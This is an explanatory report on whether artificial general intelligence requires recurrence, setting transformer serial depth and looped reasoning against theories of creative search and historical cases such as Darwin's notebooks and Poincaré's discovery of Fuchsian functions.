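# Does artificial general intelligence need recurrence and iterative search?

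## The question and the terms it depends on

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can match skilled people across nearly all intellectual work, including original work. Recurrence means feeding a computation's result back into it as input. Researchers disagree about whether AGI needs recurrence. The question arises because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, compute each word by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of processing layers, while people usually picture a discoverer as someone who spends years thinking, trying many ideas and revising them.

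The argument that AGI does need recurrence has five premises:

1. Major human creative achievements come from long, iterative thought.
2. That thought is a search through a space of ideas: people generate candidates, evaluate them and use the results to choose what to try next.
3. Such a search needs many dependent steps, each of which uses the result of the one before.
4. One run through a network with a fixed number of layers cannot supply that many steps.
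5. An AGI must be capable of such achievements.

So AGI needs substantial recurrence.

Parts of this argument have circulated for years among people who write about AI safety. *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's GPT-3, argued that people get better results by searching longer (someone who stares at a picture of a camouflaged animal for a minute may suddenly see it), and that a finite number of layers limits any such search. The essay expressed very low confidence in this view, and a note added in 2023 told readers not to assume it still stood. *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, a post written at the AI company Conjecture, contends that a system which works out the best answer on the spot needs a lot of iteration and search, and that current networks make this "quite challenging". This claim is much weaker than the "cannot" in premise 4.

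The argument also has two gaps. Its first three premises describe how people reach their achievements, so a conclusion about machines follows only if there is no other way to reach them. Premise 4 is about one run through the layers, but AI systems in ordinary use make hundreds or thousands of runs to produce one answer.

### Layers, tokens and passes

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of values, called weights, that training adjusts. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear rule to the results, and passes the new list to the next layer. In a feedforward network, the numbers pass through each layer only once, from input to output.

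Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. In each layer of a transformer, an attention step lets each position in the text gather information from earlier positions, and then a small feedforward network processes each position separately. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes a sample model with 28 layers and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens.

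A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. In autoregressive generation, the program that runs the model uses those scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of 500 tokens therefore takes 500 forward passes. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes producing each token as a fixed feedforward computation. An ordinary transformer thus uses the same number of layers to produce the last word of a proverb as to answer a hard sum in one token.

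Later passes can use what earlier passes computed, but each layer can use only results from the layers below it. Layer 10 at a new token can use what layer 9 produced at earlier tokens, but not what layer 20 produced there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a result from the top of a transformer can get back to the bottom only if the model outputs it as a token and that token is fed back in as text.

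### Serial depth

Serial depth is the number of steps that must run one after another because each needs the result of the one before. It can be much smaller than the total number of steps. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but enough people adding pairs at the same time can finish in ten rounds. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku as an example. In an easy puzzle, many blanks can be filled independently, so extra people speed it up, but in a hard one each blank depends on the others, so extra people don't help.

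Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an exact version. Rewrite the network as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. The depth of the circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. The depth of the network is then the smallest depth that any circuit for the same function can have:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of ( max over paths P in C of length(P) ),

where C ranges only over circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of weights, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of that number.

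In their example, a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output takes nine steps. The first hidden layer takes two steps, one to multiply and one to apply its non-linear rule. The second takes four, with one to multiply, two to sum four numbers in pairs and one to apply the rule. The output takes three, with one to multiply and two to sum.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives upper bounds ranging from 4,490 steps for the version with one billion weights to 11,662 for the version with 27 billion, each at the longest text the model accepts. The bound for the larger model is 11,322 + 20·log₂T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. These bounds apply to elementary arithmetic operations and don't measure how many useful reasoning steps a model takes. Still, a model with a fixed number of layers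 can perform thousands of operations in a row, so anyone who says that creative search needs "many" steps should say roughly how many and how big each step is.

### Four places for a loop

A designer can build a loop into the network's depth. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it emits a token, so applying a block of 12 layers four times performs 48 layers of computation with only 12 layers of weights. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) call this vertical recurrence in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*.

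The loop can also run inside the network across time, as in the classic recurrent network, which reads a text token by token and updates a vector that summarises what it has read so far. A text of 1,000 tokens yields a chain of 1,000 dependent updates, and the network writes no text between them. Zhu and colleagues call this kind of loop horizontal recurrence.

The loop can also run through text. In a chain of thought, a language model writes intermediate text and reads it back while working towards an answer, which autoregressive generation already allows. A token carries far less information than one of the network's internal vectors. Zhu and colleagues put it at about 15 bits, against 40,960 bits for a vector of 2,560 numbers. Some experimental systems leave out the words and feed the last layer's vector back into the first layer, which is one kind of latent reasoning (multi-step computation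 that stays in the network's internal vectors). A thousand such rounds through 28 layers make a chain 28,000 layers long, with no intermediate text for people to read.

Finally, an outside program can call the network repeatedly. DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero searches a tree of possible moves. Engineers wrote that search by hand, as *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* points out, and the network didn't learn it during training.

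These places are to some extent interchangeable. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, describe written and internal reasoning as "two placements of the same general-purpose computation". Their proof constructs a transformer that applies its block L times per token and needs only 1/L as many written tokens to simulate the same machine. But loops can differ in how much information they carry from one round to the next, so *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) separates the amount of computation from the amount of state preserved. A loop that compresses its state into a small vector may run as long as a chain of thought but have far less information available than the chain's growing written record provides.

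### A small case

Rule 110 is a set of eight fixed rules for generating rows of black and white cells, in which the colour of each cell depends on the three cells above it. Liu and colleagues treat finding the colour of the middle cell after 100 new rows as a model serial problem, because theorists expect no general way to find it without working through the rows.

Suppose a transformer has ten layers, each of which can compute one new row. The task requires 100 updates. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) calls this number the task horizon and distinguishes it from the number of times a machine applies its stack of layers. If the model has to name the colour in its first token, it can compute only as far as row 10 and has to guess.

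The same model can reach row 100, with no change to its wiring, if it writes out the rows as it goes. It can also get there if it runs its ten layers ten times before answering, or if an outside program calls it ten times and passes the latest row back in each time. An engineer could instead build a network with 100 separate layers, which would give the right answer for row 100 without a loop but would fail on row 1,000.

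Whether the task needs recurrence depends on what the word covers. If it covers only loops inside the network, the task doesn't need recurrence, because writing the rows down was enough. If it also covers loops through text and outside programs, the ten-layer model needs recurrence but the 100-layer model doesn't. Under either definition, the task needs about 100 dependent steps, wherever they are carried out. Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction between an architecture and a model, which they define as the architecture together with the way it is run. By their account, a transformer restricted to one pass has a strict limit on serial work, but the same transformer escapes that limit when it generates a chain of thought.

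### Impossible, or too expensive

A table that lists every possible starting pattern with its answer could also answer the question about the cells. After ten updates, the colour of one cell can depend on 21 cells in the top row, so the table needs 2²¹ entries, about two million, which would fit on a phone. After 100 updates, it can depend on 201 cells, and the table needs about 3 × 10⁶⁰ entries. A table that large could never be built, but in principle it would still answer the question with no recurrence and almost no depth.

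Saying that a task is impossible without recurrence is different from saying that it would take an impractical amount of computation without it. The first claim is nearly always false for problems of limited size. Liu and colleagues note that a three-layer network of unlimited width can approximate any continuous function, but trading depth for width can make the width grow exponentially. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the size of their circuits so that giant lookup tables don't count as shallow reasoning. Strict impossibility arises only when one fixed network must handle problems of every size, which is the setting most complexity results study.

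Looped language models tend to need substantially more computation to train than comparable feedforward ones, according to *Solve the Loop*. The wrong kind of loop may also run inefficiently. *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* guessed, with low confidence, that a generic recurrent network imitating AlphaZero's tree search would be perhaps a million times less efficient than the search program that engineers wrote.

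Liu and colleagues note two limits to their argument. A problem can be serial in general while most of the instances that come up in practice have shortcuts, and a rough answer computed in parallel may be good enough. Given these limits, the defensible form of premise 4 is that a single pass with feasible resources cannot carry out a long computation in which each step depends on earlier ones, for the hardest instances, when the answer has to be exact. The premise doesn't settle whether inventing a theory or a proof is such a problem.

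### The rival answers

The strictest answer is that a model needs recurrence inside it, perhaps even during training. *(Train Time) Recurrence as a necessary condition for General Intelligence* gives this answer and argues that training a network on one known intermediate step at a time, then calling it in a loop, will not lead to AGI.

A second camp replies that a feedforward network can replace search if it is deep enough and trained on enough solved problems. The compute-heavy exploration happens during training, and a forward pass then returns the kind of answer a search would have found.

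Others think a chain of thought already supplies the recurrence. One commenter on *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking* considers written reasoning "probably sufficient" if models are trained enough in using it, and sees recurrent architectures as the fallback.

The five premises support the strictest answer no more than the last one. They require the steps to come from something other than a single pass, and written text meets that requirement. To conclude that the network needs an internal loop, the argument needs a sixth premise, that written text cannot carry the steps.

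### Which AGI

Whether premise 5 is true depends on the definition of AGI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with adapted psychometric tests. Most well-educated adults have never made a major discovery, so under that definition premise 5 is false and the argument fails. Premise 5 may also be false under OpenAI's definition, since original research is a small part of the world's paid work.

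Critics have also objected to the well-educated adult standard on other grounds. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the definition leaves open whether answering prompts is enough. The second objection matters here because answering a prompt well and pursuing an idea through a year of failed attempts may be very different abilities.

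The definition in the opening paragraph includes original work, which makes premise 5 true almost by stipulation, provided that "skilled people" includes those who make discoveries. This choice favours the argument, which then depends mainly on the other four premises. The definition does not require the machine to work as people do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports the same principle from an earlier analysis of nine definitions, that an AGI is judged by what it can do, whatever process lies behind it.

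## What it means to search a conceptual space

Premise 2 describes creative thought as a search through a space of ideas. Psychologists and philosophers have defended versions of this claim since the 1950s, but they disagree about what the space contains and what counts as searching it. The disagreement matters for recurrence because only some kinds of search have to be done one step after another.

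### Problem spaces

In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory that would predict how a person performs on a given task and explain which mental processes the person uses. They wrote such theories as computer programs. An online summary (2022) of Newell and Simon's 1972 book, *Human Problem Solving*, points out that one advantage of this method is that a program can actually solve the problems it is supposed to explain.

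On their account, a problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of operators that turn one state into another. The problem space contains every state that can be reached by applying the operators, and solving the problem means finding a path from the starting state to the goal. For someone proving a theorem, a state is the list of statements proved so far, and the operators are the rules of inference.

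Such spaces grow quickly. If every state allows ten moves and the solution takes twelve, there are 10¹² sequences to choose from, so the solver needs rules of thumb about which moves to try first. Newell had learned this idea in classes taught by the mathematician George Pólya. A memoir of Newell in the National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997) calls it "the art of guided search" and says he thought it played a key role in creative thinking. Newell and Simon also wrote a RAND Corporation report on creative thinking, *The Processes of Creative Thinking* (1959).

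Each operator acts on the state that the earlier ones produced, so a solution of this kind is a chain of dependent steps. But the account fits puzzles and proofs best, because the solver knows the goal and the permitted moves from the start, while an inventor often knows neither.

### Blind variation and selective retention

In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a looser theory, which he called blind variation and selective retention (BVSR). In it, people produce variations on what they know without being able to tell which will work, test them, and keep the ones that succeed. *Universal Selection Theory* quotes his claim that this process is fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge".

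The word "blind" has caused much of the confusion. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, admits that he, the theory's most prolific defender, wrongly equated blind variations with random ones. Campbell never required randomness. Someone who checks a grid square by square searches systematically but also blindly, because they don't know beforehand which square holds the answer.

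Campbell gave examples of blindness and no definition, so Simonton supplied one. He gives each idea three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, p, is the initial probability that the person produces the idea. The second, u, is how useful the idea turns out to be, and the third, v, is how much the person already knew about its usefulness. Then

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v), and sightedness = p × u × v.

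An unlikely idea (p = 0.1) that proves very useful (u = 0.9) and began as an informed hunch (v = 0.5) scores about 0.41 for creativity. A mathematician who applies the quadratic formula has p = u = v = 1, and scores 1 for sightedness and 0 for creativity. An idea with p = 0.5, u = 1 and v = 0.5 scores 0.25 on both measures, so an idea can be partly guided and partly blind.

The definition implies that a creative idea is one whose value the thinker didn't fully know, and so had to test. Critics have called this a tautology. Simonton concedes that it can look like one, though he thinks the revised theory still makes predictions that could fail. But anyone who judges an AGI by its results cannot use this definition to show that the machine must search. Simonton gives an idea that comes instantly a p of 1, and one that comes after an hour or two of intense work a p of about 0.5. An instant idea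 therefore scores zero for creativity, however good it is. If a machine produced a correct new theory on its first attempt, Simonton's formula would rate the theory as uncreative.

Another common complaint is that experts don't think blindly. No modern chemist, for example, considers explaining a reaction by phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. *The Principle of Blind Variation* answers that such knowledge came from past trial and error, and that memory kept the results. This defends Campbell's theory as a history of knowledge, but it also concedes that someone with enough stored experience may need very little trial and error today. People who expect a trained feedforward network to replace search are relying on that possibility.

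### Conceptual spaces

BVSR doesn't specify where the variations come from. Simonton lists nineteen kinds of mechanism, from analogy to daydreaming, and counts any that produces ideas of unknown value. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden tried to say more about what limits the ideas a person can have.

*Precis of The creative mind* (Boden, 1994) treats a conceptual space as a style of thinking whose rules determine which ideas are possible in it, much as English grammar determines which strings of words are sentences. Nobody may ever have said that the deckchairs are on top of the mountain, three miles from the artificial flowers, but English grammar always allowed that sentence. For Boden, the deeper kind of creativity produces only ideas that the existing rules could not have produced.

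In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new things that the rules of a style already permit. Transformational creativity changes or drops one of the rules, so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Boden thinks the vast majority of original work by professional artists and scientists is exploratory.

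The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors uses "conceptual space" in a different, geometric sense, as part of a theory of how people represent and compare concepts. The space of colours, for example, has dimensions of hue, saturation and brightness. Each colour is a point, the distance between two points measures how different the colours are, and a concept such as "red" is a region. The argument about recurrence uses Boden's sense, in which a space needs no distances.

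### Wiggins's formal version

Boden described her spaces informally. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, noticed that she used "rules" both for what belongs in a space and for how a person finds things there. He separated the two and ended up with four components:

- U, the universe, contains every possible concept, including unfinished ones and one that is completely empty.
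- R is the set of rules that picks out which members of U belong to the conceptual space C.
- T is the traversal strategy, the method by which a particular person or program gets from some concepts to others.
- E is the set of rules for judging how good a concept is.

An expert organist and a beginner who both harmonise a tune in the style of Bach share the same R, the rules that define the conceptual space C. They differ in T, the strategy for searching that space, so the organist can harmonise the tune at sight while the beginner struggles to do it at all. A concept may even lie inside C but be unreachable for someone whose T never leads there. When a search finds nothing of value in a space that contains valuable concepts, Wiggins's remedy is usually to change T.

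The search itself is a loop. Call one round of it F. F takes the list of concepts in hand and returns a new list, using R, T and E. The searcher starts with the empty concept and applies F again and again, so the concepts they can reach are

start ∪ F(start) ∪ F(F(start)) ∪ …

The standard formal account of creative search is recurrent, since the output of each round becomes the input to the next. But Wiggins puts no limit on how much F can do in one round. With a good enough T, a single application could lead from a blank page to a finished theory, while a poor T might need a million. So although the loop seems to support the argument for recurrence, calling creative thought a search in Wiggins's sense doesn't determine its serial depth.

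### When the space itself has to change

The main objection to all these theories is that the greatest creative acts aren't searches of a space, because the space didn't contain the idea. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), Boden writes that the deepest cases of creativity involve a thought the thinker could not have had before, given the conceptual spaces in their mind.

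BACON, a family of programs that Herbert Simon's group began in the 1970s, illustrates Boden's idea. The programs recovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law of planetary motion from earlier scientists' data. But their designers had programmed them to look for mathematical relationships and to try the simplest first. Boden points out that the original scientists' greater achievement was to ask whether mathematics could describe such events at all.

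Wiggins replies that changing the rules is also a search. A rule set is an expression in some language, so a searcher can explore a higher space of rule sets by generating new ones, evaluating them and using the results to generate more. A new rule set is valuable if it allows at least one new concept that E rates highly. He adds that the searcher must in some sense be aware of the rules, because it can't deliberately vary a rule it has no way to represent.

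Boden doesn't accept that this removes the distinction between exploration and transformation. Exploration leaves the rules of the space unchanged, while transformation changes some of them, even if higher rules govern the change. She is right, but the distinction supports the objection less than it might seem to. She grants that there is no sharp line between the two, since any rule change, however trivial, permits something new. And as Wiggins notes, a transformation that adds one minor idea to a space may matter less than discovering an idea already inside it that is very hard to find.

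Computers can carry out this higher-level search, at least crudely. In 1991, Karl Sims wrote a graphics program that mutates the programs that draw its pictures, sometimes nesting one inside another. A person picks which results to breed from. The pictures it produces can look quite unlike their ancestors. According to Boden, it transforms them almost too readily, because it can't keep to a style long enough for anyone to explore it. The artist William Latham allowed only small changes, such as altering a number, and got images he couldn't have imagined that still looked like his own work.

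What counts as a transformation also depends on who is searching. Boden describes an early geometry program by Herbert Gelernter that proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its mirror image, as the ancient mathematician Pappus had done. Pappus imagined lifting the triangle out of the plane and putting it back, which went beyond the two dimensions of Euclid's plane geometry. The program had no representation of a third dimension. It stored triangles as lists of letters and found the proof by brute force. Boden concludes that the program wasn't creative, and that seems fair as a claim about psychology. But the written proof was the same, so an idea that requires a transformation for one thinker may lie within the ordinary search space of another.

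### Dropping Euclid's fifth axiom

Boden cites non-Euclidean geometry as an example of a space transformed by dropping a constraint. Euclid built his geometry on five axioms. The fifth, in its usual modern form, is that through a point not on a given line, exactly one line can be drawn that never meets the first. For about two thousand years mathematicians tried to prove it from the other four. In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri assumed it was false, hoping to reach a contradiction. He derived many strange theorems but found no real contradiction, and rejected the system anyway because it conflicted with his idea of a straight line. Around 1830 Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai separately published much the same system as a geometry in its own right. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami modeled it inside Euclidean geometry, which showed that it could be inconsistent only if Euclid's geometry was too.

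The objection passes part of this test, because the angles of a triangle in the new geometry add up to less than 180 degrees, and nobody could have derived that from Euclid's five axioms, however long they worked.

The reply also works well for geometry. If a searcher can keep, drop or negate each of Euclid's five axioms, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible sets, including Euclid's own, which is a tiny space to search. The new theorems come from negating the fifth axiom, since dropping it leaves only the theorems that both geometries share. But geometry is a favourable case, because Euclid had written his rules down, which made Wiggins's condition of awareness easy to meet. In most arts and sciences, as Boden says, the rules are largely unspoken. Even in geometry, the 243 options are easy to list only once someone has thought of treating axioms as optional.

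The hard part was evaluating the candidates, since there were so few that generating them can't have taken so long. To find out whether a set of axioms was worth anything, someone had to work out its consequences, theorem by theorem. The search through rule sets was short and wide, but evaluating each set required a long search of the ordinary kind.

Saccheri's case also exposes a gap in the reply. He had already generated the new theorems, but he had no standard by which they were worth having, because he was looking for the truth about lines and they looked false to him. In Wiggins's terms, E had to change as well as R. Wiggins leaves the question of how discoveries change the evaluation rules to future work. One could add a search for better standards, but that search would need a standard of its own. So the reply shows that a change of rules can take the form of a search when the searcher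 has some way to judge the result, but it does not explain where new ways of judging come from.

*Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) reports the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley's argument that the steps towards an ambitious result often look nothing like the result, so a searcher who keeps only what seems closer to the goal will throw them away. YouTube, for example, began as a video dating site, and Saccheri was trying to defend the old geometry when he produced theorems that were steps towards a new one. Stanley recommends searching for novelty instead of progress towards the goal. This is still a search, because the searcher generates candidates, evaluates them and builds on them.

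### The lock with ten dials

None of these theories settles whether the search has to proceed one step at a time. A simple lock makes the trade-off exact.

The lock has ten dials with ten digits each. The searcher has unlimited copies of it, so all the tries in a round can happen at once. After each round, the searcher learns how many leading dials were right in each combination before the first wrong one.

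With ten rounds, the searcher can settle one dial at a time. They try all ten digits on the first dial, keep the right one and move on to the next, so all ten dials take at most 100 tries. With five rounds, they have to settle two dials per round, and each pair of dials has 100 settings. With a single round, they can't use any feedback and have to try every combination.

| Rounds | Dials settled per round | Tries per round | Total tries |
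|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 2 | 100 | 500 |
| 2 | 5 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 |

For r rounds, where r divides evenly into ten, the total number of tries is r × 10^(10/r). The number of rounds is the serial depth of the search. A search can therefore use fewer dependent steps by making more tries in parallel, but the total rises steeply. Going from ten rounds to five multiplies the number of tries by 5, from five to two by 400, and from two to one by 50,000.

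A longer lock, with 100 dials, takes 1,000 tries in 100 rounds, 5,000 in 50 rounds, and 10¹⁰⁰ in one round, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Halving the number of rounds takes only five times as many tries, but eliminating nearly all of them is infeasible. So even a search that benefits from many dependent steps seldom requires a specific number of them, and a machine with a lot of parallel hardware can use fewer than a person would.

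The advantage of searching step by step depends on the feedback. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, the searcher may need 10¹⁰ tries in any order, and waiting for each round's results before starting the next helps almost nothing. If the feedback about the first dial is wrong, the step-by-step searcher fixes the wrong digit and wastes every later round, while someone who tries all the combinations still opens the lock. Prior knowledge also matters, because a searcher who already knows seven of the ten digits can open the lock in one round of 1,000 tries.

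### Taking turns and learning

A search can be independent or adaptive. An independent search needs no recurrence because no attempt depends on the result of another. The searcher can run every attempt at the same time and then only has to compare the results. An adaptive search uses each result to choose what to try next, so it needs recurrence unless the searcher can run enough attempts in parallel to do without that feedback.

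Independent trials are easy to mistake for trials that build on each other, because people do both one at a time. Simonton distinguishes simultaneous testing, such as a clinical trial that compares three treatments, from sequential testing, such as a physicist running through a series of thought experiments. But sequential tests can still be independent. When James Watson used models to work out how the bases of DNA fit together, he knew, on Simonton's account, that one of four combinations had to work. He tried them in turn, but four assistants with four models could have tried them all at once. Thomas Edison's search for a lamp filament left more room for learning. A filament had to meet several requirements, and one that didn't last gave a clue to what the next one needed.

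Simonton adds that people can rarely weigh several ideas at once, because working memory is too small. People may therefore consider ideas one at a time partly because of this limit, even if the problem itself doesn't require it. Premise 3 requires the steps to depend on each other, so showing that people take them in order is not enough to support it.

The geometry case contains both kinds of search. Each of 243 mathematicians could have taken one set of axioms and worked alone, but finding a proof within a set is more like opening the lock. If a proof has 50 lines and each line has ten plausible choices, guessing the whole proof at once could take 10⁵⁰ tries. Building it line by line would take at most 500, provided the mathematician could tell after each line whether it was right. Mathematicians usually can't tell that soon, and Saccheri couldn't tell even after he had finished.

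## How much human creative work depends on long iterative thought

Premise 1 is that major human creative achievements come from long, iterative thought. There is strong evidence that these achievements take a long time, but weaker evidence that creators spend that time thinking. This is because they also spend those years learning their field, collecting facts and starting new projects, and because most experiments on creative thinking last only minutes.

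### Darwin's notebooks

Charles Darwin left an unusually full record of how he arrived at natural selection. The psychologist Howard Gruber studied it in *Darwin on Man*. The book also contains Darwin's early notebooks, which Barrett (1974) transcribed and annotated in *Early writings of Charles Darwin*.

In a journal entry quoted in De Beer's *Darwin's Notebooks on Transmutation of Species* (1960), Darwin wrote that South American fossils and the species of the Galápagos had struck him from about March 1837, and that he opened his first notebook on transmutation of species that July. He first looked for an explanation in heredity and reproduction. One of the three trees he drew in the notebook has become an emblem of evolution. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, he drew it to work on a narrower problem, the balance between the numbers of living and extinct species. At that stage,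 it mattered to him that new species consistently replaced old ones.

The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Darwin's species notebooks* quotes a letter of about 14 September 1838, in which Darwin told the geologist Charles Lyell that he had filled notebook after notebook with facts, "which begin to group themselves clearly under sub-laws". Two weeks later he was reading Thomas Malthus's essay on population, which argued that populations grow until scarcity eliminates their weakest members, and he then abandoned his reproductive theory. According to Gruber, as summarized by the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, Darwin had long known Malthus's idea, but its dramatic wording led him to see that the process that destroyed weak forms could also create new ones. Gruber uses the earlier notebook entries to argue that this apparently sudden insight was the culmination of what came before.

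Even this record was incomplete, because Darwin had cut pages out of the notebooks. Without those pages, de Beer dated Darwin's reading of Malthus to 3 October. The missing pages appeared in print in 1967, and Herbert, in *Darwin, Malthus, and Selection*, points to a passage in them dated 28 September.

Darwin's case is good evidence for premise 1. He held a theory, replaced it, and judged the new one against facts he had assembled while working on the old one. He had also known Malthus's idea for years without making anything of it, which suggests that the notebook work changed what he could do with it. But the notebooks record one change of whole theory in about fifteen months. He must have taken thousands of smaller steps, and the notebooks don't show how many of them depended on each other. He took another 21 years to publish *On the Origin of Species*, but he didn't spend all that time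 thinking about the theory, since he worked mostly on barnacles for about eight of those years.

### Poincaré's fortnight

The mathematician Henri Poincaré worked on a much shorter timescale. Around 1880 he discovered what he called Fuchsian functions, whose values stay the same when you apply certain transformations to their inputs, much as the sine of an angle stays the same when you add 360 degrees. He described the discovery in *L'Invention Mathématique* in 1908.

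For fifteen days, Henri Poincaré tried to prove that functions of the kind he later called Fuchsian could not exist. He sat at his table for an hour or two each day, tried many combinations and got nowhere. Then one evening he drank black coffee and couldn't sleep. Ideas collided "until pairs interlocked", and by morning he had established that a class of these functions did exist, the opposite of what he had set out to prove.

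Poincaré next set out deliberately to write the functions as one series divided by another. He used an analogy with elliptic functions, an older family, to work out what properties the series should have. He then left on a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus in Coutances, it came to him that the transformations behind his functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once, but he still checked the result when he got home.

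Poincaré's fortnight of failure took 15 to 30 hours at the table, which is longer than a laboratory experiment but shorter than the work in Darwin's notebooks. He was recalling events from nearly thirty years earlier and could report only the thoughts he had noticed. Still, his account shows later results depending on earlier ones. He needed the functions before he could look for their series, and the transformations before he could recognise them in another field.

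### Ten years of preparation

Two famous cases can't show what is typical, and people probably remember the discoveries that come with good stories. *Cognitive Processes in Creativity* (Hayes, 1990) describes three studies of whole groups of creators. Each study counted the years from the start of a person's serious interest in the art, for instance when a composer began piano lessons in earnest, to that person's first notable work.

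| Group | What counted as notable | Early years |
|---|---|---|
| 76 composers | At least five recordings on sale | Of more than 500 works, three came before year ten, in years eight and nine |
| 131 painters | A reproduction in any of 11 histories of art | About six years without notable work |
| 66 poets | A place in the *Norton Anthology of Poetry* | None before year five; 55 of the 66 had none before year ten |

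Hayes did the first two studies, and Wishbow did the third. On average, the composers' output of notable works rose quickly from year 10 to year 25, stayed level until about year 45 and then declined. Experts in the arts had told both researchers to expect no consistent pattern, because the creators lived in different centuries and had different goals.

These numbers measure preparation, though, and premise 1 is about thought. Hayes suggests that composers, painters and poets spend their early years acquiring knowledge and skill, as future chess grandmasters do. If so, most of that decade is more like training a neural network than answering a question. Learning is also iterative, but it happens before the person starts on a particular piece, and premise 4 is about what a network does after training. A prepared person can sometimes work very fast. Mozart wrote his Linz Symphony in about four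 days in 1783, more than twenty years after he began composing.

The ten-year rule also has critics. Simonton, in *Creative development as acquired expertise*, cites an investigation of 120 classical composers in which the most productive and eminent had trained for fewer years before they began composing seriously, and then took fewer years to make their first lasting contribution. If practice alone produced great composers, we would expect the best to need at least as much of it as the rest.

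Revision fits the premise better, because each draft starts from the one before. Hayes quotes Dylan Thomas, who said that almost any poem takes fifty to a hundred revisions, and Tchaikovsky, who said that he had to critically examine whatever he had set down "in a moment of ardour". Thomas is one of the few major artists who have given a number for their iterations. The number is fairly small, although each revision involved a good deal of thought. Hayes admits that the evidence on whether creative people revise better than others is "scant at best".

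### More attempts or better ones

Simonton's research on productivity suggests that great work may also take so long because creators need many attempts. Under his equal-odds rule, a person's number of hits is roughly proportional to the number of works they produce. If each work has the same chance h of success, someone who produces T works can expect hT hits, so a composer with 200 works and a 5% chance each time would expect ten.

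The rule fits a good deal of data. Across the lifespan, output of major works typically correlates with output of minor works at 0.50 to 0.75. Young (2023) quotes the economist Matt Clancy on a study of scientists' careers, in which any paper, early or late, had about the same chance of being its author's most cited, even though scientists' average citations fall as they get older. Scientific American's *Why Creativity Is a Numbers Game* gives the example of Thomas Edison, who obtained 1,093 patents, about one every three weeks over his career, most of them unsuccessful.

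If a creator's hundredth work is no more likely to be a hit than the tenth, the argument for recurrence is weaker. The creator would have learned little about producing hits from the works in between, and a hundred equally skilled people could in principle have made one work each at the same time. The career would then be a series of independent trials, which need no recurrence between works, even if making each work took a long chain of steps.

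But the rule has exceptions. Mozart's share of hits rose steeply with age (a correlation of 0.91), although he was in one of Simonton's samples. Pacific Standard's *You Can’t Hurry Greatness* reports a study of five songwriters whose work improved gradually over a long period, with their best work coming late. *Strict Equal Odds*, by Forthmann, Szardenings and colleagues, proposes a stricter test. If every work by every person has the same chance of success, the number of hits should scatter around hT with a variance of about Th(1 − h), or roughly three hits either way for the composer with 200 works. More scatter suggests that people differ in their hit rates, while significantly less scatter is strong evidence against the rule. The paper recommends equal odds as a useful baseline.

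Hayes's figures can't settle the dispute because he counted only notable works. The ten years in which his composers produced none could mean that they wrote badly, wrote little, or both.

### Ten minutes with a brick

In experiments, psychologists can track the ideas themselves, though over much shorter periods. Since the 1950s, they have asked people to list unusual uses for everyday objects and found that later ideas tend to be more original than earlier ones, a pattern called the serial order effect.

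Beaty and Silvia (2012), in *Why do ideas get more creative across time?*, gave 133 students ten minutes to think of uses for a brick. Software recorded when each one arrived, and three raters scored each idea's creativity from 1 to 5 without knowing when it came or who wrote it. Scores rose sharply over time and flattened slightly towards the end. Students produced the most ideas in the first minute and fewer after that.

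The classic explanation for why people's later ideas are more creative is that thoughts spread gradually from obvious associations to remote ones. Beaty and Silvia prefer another explanation, that people notice a strategy has stopped working and change it. In an earlier study they cite, about 97% of participants began by recalling uses they already knew for an object, which gave dull answers, and most later switched to a better strategy, such as taking the object apart in their minds. If this explanation is right, people who are better at controlling their thinking should need less time to reach creative ideas. Beaty and Silvia tested fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and found that creativity increased less over time in people with higher intelligence. A strong thinker may start with ideas as creative as those a weaker one reaches after several minutes,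 so the amount of iteration a task needs depends partly on who is doing it.

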